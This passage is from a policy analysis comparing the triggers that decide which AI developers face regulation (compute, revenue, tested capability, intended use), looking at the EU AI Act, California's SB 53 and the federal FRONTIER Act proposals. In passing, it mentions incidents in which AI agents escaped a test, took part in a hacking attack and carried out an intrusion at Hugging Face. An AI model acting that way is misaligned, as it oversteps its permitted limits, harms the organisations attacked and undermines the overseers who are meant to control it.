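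The same recital exempts models used only for internal processes, provided these processes are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. However, it adds that systemic-risk models should always be subject to their duties (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*). The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accordingly denies these models the exemption, so a company could not use it to keep an agent built on its most powerful model outside the Act.

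The research exclusions are a bigger problem for the Commission. One exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this narrowly, so that it doesn't cover research aimed at a product. He compares it with EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. A court that also required controlled conditions might be reluctant to exempt a test from which the agents escaped. But the comparison has limits, since some purely scientific projects are enormous, and the AI Act doesn't define scientific research.

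Another exclusion covers any research, testing or development before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service. This is OpenAI's best argument, because it was testing the prototype at the time. But if its staff were already using the prototype for everyday programming, the Commission could argue that OpenAI had put it into service before the test began. The Commission would still need to show a link to the EU, such as employees there who used the system or its output. If OpenAI only tested the model in the United States, the Act probably did not cover it.

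The Commission may not need to win that argument. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, OpenAI breached its duties as the provider of the models it does sell, so the prototype's own status matters less. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act goes that far. This second argument is easier to make for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack and reached the public, than for a prototype that never left the company. It would not work against a developer with nothing on the EU market.

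For this reason, the compute trigger gets only a "perhaps" for Hugging Face. The weakness comes from the EU's rule about when duties start. California's SB 53 also uses compute but doesn't have this weakness.

### How many companies each trigger affects

A trigger that covers a case may also cover thousands of harmless companies. The table lists the narrowest triggers first. Its figures come from different years and count different things, so they show only rough orders of magnitude.

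| Trigger | Who would have duties | Rough number |
|---|---|---|
| Developer size | Companies that build the most advanced models | 5 to 10 American firms in 2025, by Ball and Ramakrishnan's estimate |
| Training compute | Providers of models above 10^25 FLOP | About 30 models in April 2025, with a median forecast of 165 by the end of 2028 |
| Tested capability | Providers of models above the passing score | Depends on the score |
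| Training data | Anyone who trains a model on the listed material | Depends on the list |
| Intended use | Makers and users of tools for listed tasks | Potentially every employer, lender or school that uses one |
| Personal data | Anyone who handles information about people, outside the household exemption | Nearly every organisation |

Fewer companies than models exceed a compute threshold, because a large developer usually has several models above it. Secure Privacy estimates that 5 to 15 providers worldwide exceed the EU's threshold but gives no source. In August the Office sent requests to more than 30 providers, which shows how many companies the wider category of general-purpose models covers.

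If tested capability is the trigger, the choice of threshold can greatly change which models are covered. On the hacking test that Moonshot used, a threshold of 80% would cover at least two open-weight models, Moonshot's own K3.1 Pro and a DeepSeek model. A threshold of 85% would cover only the DeepSeek model, while 30% would cover both and the older Kimi K3. Anyone whose model might be above the threshold also has to pay for testing, even if the model turns out to be below it.

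A training data rule could be very narrow or very broad, depending on the data it covers. A rule limited to the most sensitive pathogen data would affect hardly anyone beyond the few laboratories that hold it, while a rule on cyberattack material would affect much of the security industry.

The last two triggers cover so many organisations that what the duties require matters more than how many organisations they cover. Suppose, using invented figures, that a safety programme costs each of ten large developers $10 million a year, while keeping records of AI-assisted hiring costs each of 500,000 employers $300. The developers would pay $100 million in total and the employers $150 million, although few employers would notice the expense. If each employer also needed a $5,000 impact assessment, their combined bill would rise by $2.5 billion, which is why a broad trigger is tolerable only if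 its duties are light.

Breadth also affects how much compliance effort is wasted. If every customer of the office assistant in the earlier example had duties as the user of a high-risk system, 98% would be complying with rules for something they never did. A size trigger wastes less effort because each company it covers could plausibly cause serious harm.

### If the cases had been different

Three of the five cases involve hacking, which favours triggers designed for powerful models. Cases 1 and 2 are ordinary harms, which affect one person or a few at a time but can happen every day. The other three were not disasters, but similar events could be if an agent attacked a power grid or many hospitals at once.

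If a trigger succeeds only when its cell has three clear yeses, the personal data trigger succeeds in both ordinary cases and none of the three hacking cases. The developer size trigger fails in both ordinary cases and succeeds in two of the hacking cases. If a legislator gives ordinary harms a share *w* of the total weight, personal data scores *w* and developer size scores two-thirds of (1 − *w*). Personal data therefore scores higher only if ordinary harms get more than 40% of the weight.

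The calculation is crude, and changing a single cell can change the result. If the Commission establishes that the Act covered OpenAI's prototype, compute will score as high as developer size. If developer size failed in the espionage case, personal data would need only a quarter of the weight to tie. The score also ignores cost, which counts heavily against personal data unless most organisations have very light duties.

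The weight that disasters deserve depends partly on a probability nobody can measure. Suppose agents unfairly reject 20,000 job applicants a year, and there is a 1% chance each year of an attack that cuts a million patients off from care. The expected number of patients affected is 10,000 a year, half the number of applicants. If the chance is 3%, the expected number is 30,000. A survey could estimate how many applicants are unfairly rejected, but no amount of past data would settle whether the chance of the attack is 1% or 3%. A legislator may also think that losing medical care is far worse than losing an interview, or that some disasters are bad enough to justify precautions even if they are very unlikely.

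Replacing a single case would also change the ranking. If software sold to a bank for credit scoring replaced the mattress order, intended use would clearly succeed in that case, because the software's maker would have duties before the sale and could test the software for the decision it would make. Intended use looks weak in the table mainly because both ordinary cases involve agents with no fixed purpose.

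Suppose we replace the Hugging Face intrusion with a case in which a criminal uses a small biological model that a little-known laboratory trained on restricted pathogen data. If the law covered such data, the training data trigger would succeed in two of the three cases of this kind. The compute and developer size triggers would each succeed only in the espionage case, because the laboratory would have neither a large model nor a large budget.

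## Combining triggers and keeping them up to date

None of the six triggers worked well for both the everyday harms and the hacking cases, so a drafter will probably need more than one. California's SB 53 already uses both training compute and revenue to trigger its heaviest duties. The way a law combines its triggers can affect who it covers as much as the choice of triggers, and a combination that works this year may miss an important developer two years later.

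### All, any, or one after another

A law with several triggers can impose a duty when all of them are met or when any one of them is. It can also use a trigger that is easy to check to select which cases to assess against one that is harder to check.

A law that applies only to developers who meet every trigger stays narrow, but a developer escapes it by missing just one. If meeting any one trigger is enough, those gaps close, but the law also covers every harmless company that meets one.

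Suppose there are ten dangerous developers and 1,000 harmless ones, and each of two tests catches 80% of the dangerous developers and 10% of the harmless ones. If the tests' errors are independent, a rule that applies only to developers caught by both tests covers 64% of the dangerous developers (about six) and 1% of the harmless ones (ten). A rule that applies to developers caught by either test covers 96% of the dangerous developers (nearly all ten) and 19% of the harmless ones (190). In practice the errors overlap more, since a company with a small budget usually trains small models too. Both tests will therefore tend to miss a dangerous small developer, and accepting either one will help less than the calculation suggests.

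The third method is the filter that Heim and Koessler defend. Regulators might use training compute to decide which models need a test of hacking ability, then impose heavy duties only on those that score high. The same models would face heavy duties if the law required both high compute and a high score, but filtering costs less because fewer developers pay for testing.

### Four invented developers

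The table applies four possible rules to four invented companies.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of largest model (FLOP) | 5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Yearly revenue | $20 billion | $100 million | $5 billion | $2 billion |
| Yearly AI research spending | $10 billion | $1.5 billion | $300 million | $800 million |
| **Both 10^26 FLOP and $500 million revenue** | Yes | No | No | No |
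| **Either 10^26 FLOP or $500 million revenue** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **10^25 FLOP alone** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **$1 billion research spending alone** | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A rule that applies only above both the compute and revenue thresholds covers only A. B has used twice the threshold amount of compute, but it has too few customers to meet the revenue threshold.

If meeting either trigger is enough, the law covers all four companies, C and D because of their revenue alone. C might be a retailer that has trained its own shopping assistant. The law would also need to be limited to companies that train AI models, or it would cover every supermarket chain with enough revenue.

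The two single triggers give different results for D. D's model took slightly less compute than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A legislator who wants to cover only the most advanced models can leave D out, but one who worries about any model that could help a criminal break into a hospital probably has to include it.

A regulator could use 10^25 FLOP as a filter and give A, B and D a hacking test. If A and D scored above the test's cutoff and B didn't, A and D would get the heavy duties, even though D used less compute and spent less on research than B. None of the four rules in the table would have covered only those two.

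C's model falls below the compute threshold, so C never takes the test. That could be a mistake, since DeepSeek-V3 took less than half as much compute as C's model and still beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks. A compute filter therefore needs another way to select models for testing, such as the European Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold.

### Matching the measure to the aim

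In the California expert report of June 2025, published about three months before SB 53 became law, Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds into four kinds. A threshold can measure the developer (such as its number of employees), the resources used to build the model (such as training compute), the model itself (such as its score on a hacking test) or the model's impact (such as how many businesses use it).

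One recommendation is that legislators start with the measure closest to the law's purpose. A law meant to spare start-ups can exempt companies with few staff or little revenue. Test results are a better trigger for a law meant to prevent misuse of a particular ability, and the number of users is a better trigger for one meant to prevent large-scale disruption from widely used models.

Practical problems may then force a compromise. The figure may become known too late. A law can hardly require care in choosing training data if developers learn only after release that it covers them. People may also disagree on how to measure the figure, or outsiders may be unable to check it. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI law in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, and very few complied.

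For these reasons, they advise against using training compute alone and would use it as a first filter at most. They also warn against ordinary measures of company size. A headcount threshold would miss some leading AI developers, which have few employees, but cover huge firms from other industries that are only trying AI out. C would be such a firm if it were a retailer.

SB 53 follows this advice only in part. It combines compute with revenue, but revenue shows what a company can afford and is weak evidence of what its model can do. Bommasani and colleagues found test results and impact more promising for managing risk, but doubted that enough trustworthy tests existed. Developers may also not know how many people use their open models.

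### The federal proposals

Congress has several proposals to choose from. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released the first, a discussion draft, on 4 June (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would cover developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have more than $50 million in revenue. The heaviest duties would begin at $500 million in revenue, as in the state laws.

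On 23 July the two representatives and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, which Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes as part of the same project. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers. The lowest covers anyone who trains a model above 10^26 operations. The other two add criteria based on revenue and spending on AI development, counted together with affiliates over the previous 36 months. Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it, as Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains.

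| Proposal | Whom it would cover | Which of the four developers |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Above 10^26 operations and $50 million revenue; heavier duties above $500 million | A with heavier duties, B with lighter ones |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026: lowest tier | Above 10^26 operations | A and B |
| FRONTIER Act: middle tier | Also above $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A and B |
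| FRONTIER Act: top tier | Also above $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | A |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), August 2026 | At least 10^26 FLOP and at least $100 million spent on training in the past year | A and B, if enough of B's research spending goes on training |

The FRONTIER Act would require developers in its lowest tier to publish transparency reports and report serious incidents. The middle tier would add a safety framework, registration and a yearly audit, and the top tier would add continuing assessment by a licensed private organisation. B would have only the lighter duties under the June draft, but would need a framework and an audit under the July bill.

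The bill also counts the money for a large chip purchase when the developer pays or owes it, regardless of how accountants spread the cost. A $2 billion purchase of training chips would therefore keep a developer above the $1 billion spending threshold for three years. But the middle tier also requires revenue, so a start-up with $3 billion in the bank and no revenue would stay in the lowest tier. ARI's proposal has no revenue test and would treat that start-up like any other large developer.

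The FRONTIER Act also applies triggers in sequence. Once a developer is covered because of its compute, the Commerce Secretary could restrict its model for up to 90 days after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Extending the restriction would require a new finding. A provisional order could come sooner but would expire after 45 days. The federal government could not use any other power to restrict a frontier model on those grounds, which might rule out another export-control order like the one that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June.

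OpenAI's blueprint, also from June, would require government testing before release but doesn't say which models this would apply to. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision analysis, Khan (2026) points out that the blueprint's promise to protect start-ups depends entirely on that missing threshold and on who pays. The blueprint also leaves "severe risk" undefined, though several of its duties rely on the term.

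Anthropic published its own framework eight days later. It compares AI testing to the work of the Federal Aviation Administration. It would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails, whereas the testers OpenAI proposed could not stop a release. Google has also published a blueprint, according to ARI.

None of these proposals has become law. In August, after the Hugging Face intrusion, FRONTIER Act sponsor Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still showed no action since the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July. Later that month, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had reached no consensus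 and that President Trump remained opposed to regulation. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

All three proposals with a compute threshold set it at 10^26, so they leave out D. The 10^25 threshold that David Sacks attacked in November would include it.

### Why thresholds age

A fixed compute threshold catches more models each year as training runs grow, including some with no unusual abilities for their time. Meanwhile, better algorithms let capable models stay below the threshold.

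If better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, two years of progress multiplies the value of each operation by about 6.3. D could then use the same 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model as capable as one that takes 1.9 × 10^26 today. That is almost exactly what B has now, but D would still be far below a threshold of 10^26.

The two errors need opposite corrections. A legislator who wants the law to keep covering only the leading developers should raise the threshold, while one who wants it to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability should lower it. If the law doesn't state its aim, the agency can't tell which correction to make.

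Other triggers also go out of date. Inflation and growth push more companies past a revenue threshold each year. Developers may train models on the questions in a hacking test, or models may improve until nearly all of them pass. A list of restricted data loses its value once somebody posts the data online, and a list of high-risk uses becomes incomplete when customers find new ones.

### Who may move the line

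Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 threshold, and add other benchmarks and indicators, to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. A change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

The law firm Orrick explains in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year and recommend changes to the legislature, which may ignore them. Orrick warns that there is no guarantee the thresholds will keep pace. The draft Great American AI Act has a similar procedure, under which CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would make yearly recommendations beginning by January 2028.

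The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds. The official would have to review them at least every two years and publish the reasons for each decision. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

The bill requires the official to set thresholds that cover the developers who pose a catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms. But more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, which the bill doesn't let the official do. If D became as dangerous as B is today, only Congress could bring it under the law.

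The restriction is defensible because an agency that could lower the threshold could extend its own authority to thousands of small firms that Congress never meant to regulate. But in later disputes it favours companies that want less regulation, because they can ask the agency to raise the threshold, while anyone who wants more regulation has to persuade Congress.

If every change is left to a legislature, elected representatives decide who must comply, and companies can usually see a change coming. But legislation is slow, and Congress has yet to pass a first version. An agency can act faster and sees the companies' reports, but it may depend on them for technical knowledge. Khan warns that a body which keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party before it. Public consultation and a duty to give reasons, which American law already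 requires for binding rules, reduce that danger but take time.

A legislature could also set a range, such as 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP, and let the agency choose a threshold within it. The agency could then raise or lower the threshold to correct errors, but not so far that the law reached every small firm. Changing the measure itself seems better left to the legislature, since replacing compute with revenue or test scores changes what the law is about. ARI's whole scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, so legislators would at least have to revisit the definition.

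A formula can raise a threshold without any new decision. Kumar and Manning's would set it at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model so far. But this would also end the duties attached to a dangerous model merely because a competitor had trained a much larger one.

An outdated federal threshold would do more harm if states could not fill the gap. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, so a state that noticed D's progress might be unable to act. ARI would let states set stricter rules than the federal ones.

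### Signs that a trigger is failing

An agency that can change a threshold still has to notice when the threshold has stopped working. One warning sign is a cluster of models just below it. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP. If eight developers announced models at about 9 × 10^25 FLOP and none announced one between 1 and 2 × 10^26, they would probably be avoiding the threshold. The cluster could have another cause, such as developers using data centres of similar size, but that would be hard to believe if the cluster moved when the threshold did.

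Serious incidents at companies outside the law are stronger evidence. One may be bad luck, but several in a year from developers like D would suggest that the line is too high. However, these companies don't have to report anything. Bommasani and colleagues recommend combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, which would let a regulator hear about a model whose developer has no duties. Such reports can also reveal harms that nobody thought to list, which is especially useful for general-purpose agents.

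For the same reason, the definition of an incident shouldn't be too narrow. Bommasani and colleagues suggest starting with a narrow set of harms, so that important reports don't get lost among trivial ones, and widening it later. But a narrow definition can miss important incidents, as SB 53's definition missed the Hugging Face intrusion. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt.

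An agency should also look at what its triggers catch. If it tests thirty models just above its threshold over three years and finds nothing dangerous, it can probably raise the threshold. If the Commission had to keep designating models below 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold would be too high. If almost nobody registers under a law on hiring software, employers are more likely to be ignoring the law than to have stopped using the software.

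### What a regulator can handle

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August. The unit's workload depends on how the law combines its triggers.

A law that applies only to companies meeting several triggers at once leaves regulators with few companies to supervise. They might have to check the compute and revenue of ten developers, most of which already publish accounts. It is harder to monitor companies just outside the law's scope, because they don't have to send the regulator any figures.

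Applying duties whenever any one trigger is met produces far more paperwork. If 5,000 companies each filed one report a year, each member of the unit would have about 140 to read and no time left to test models. Collecting reports can also be expensive. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that compulsory cyber incident reports will cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be far greater.

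Filtering models before testing them leaves fewer to test, but still requires people who can run the tests. If 24 of the 36 staff worked in teams of four, and a thorough evaluation took a team three months, the unit could evaluate 24 models a year. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies an average of about 37 new models a year above 10^25 FLOP until the end of 2028, more than the unit could evaluate. Their moving threshold would select only 14 to 16. The AI Act avoids this limit by making providers test their own models. The Office can then choose which results to check, but it has to rely on the providers for the rest.

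American proposals try to expand the government's capacity. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the Great American AI Act draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts more than the normal government scale. Under ARI's plan, once private examiners share the work, developers would pay into a fund that the regulator would run and the examiners would be paid from. No examiner could earn more than a set share of its revenue from any one developer.

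Khan notes that with only about five leading laboratories, government-run assessment might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. That would change if the law also covered companies like D. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline for testing it. Covering more companies without adding staff at CAISI would therefore make it more likely that a dangerous model reached the public untested.
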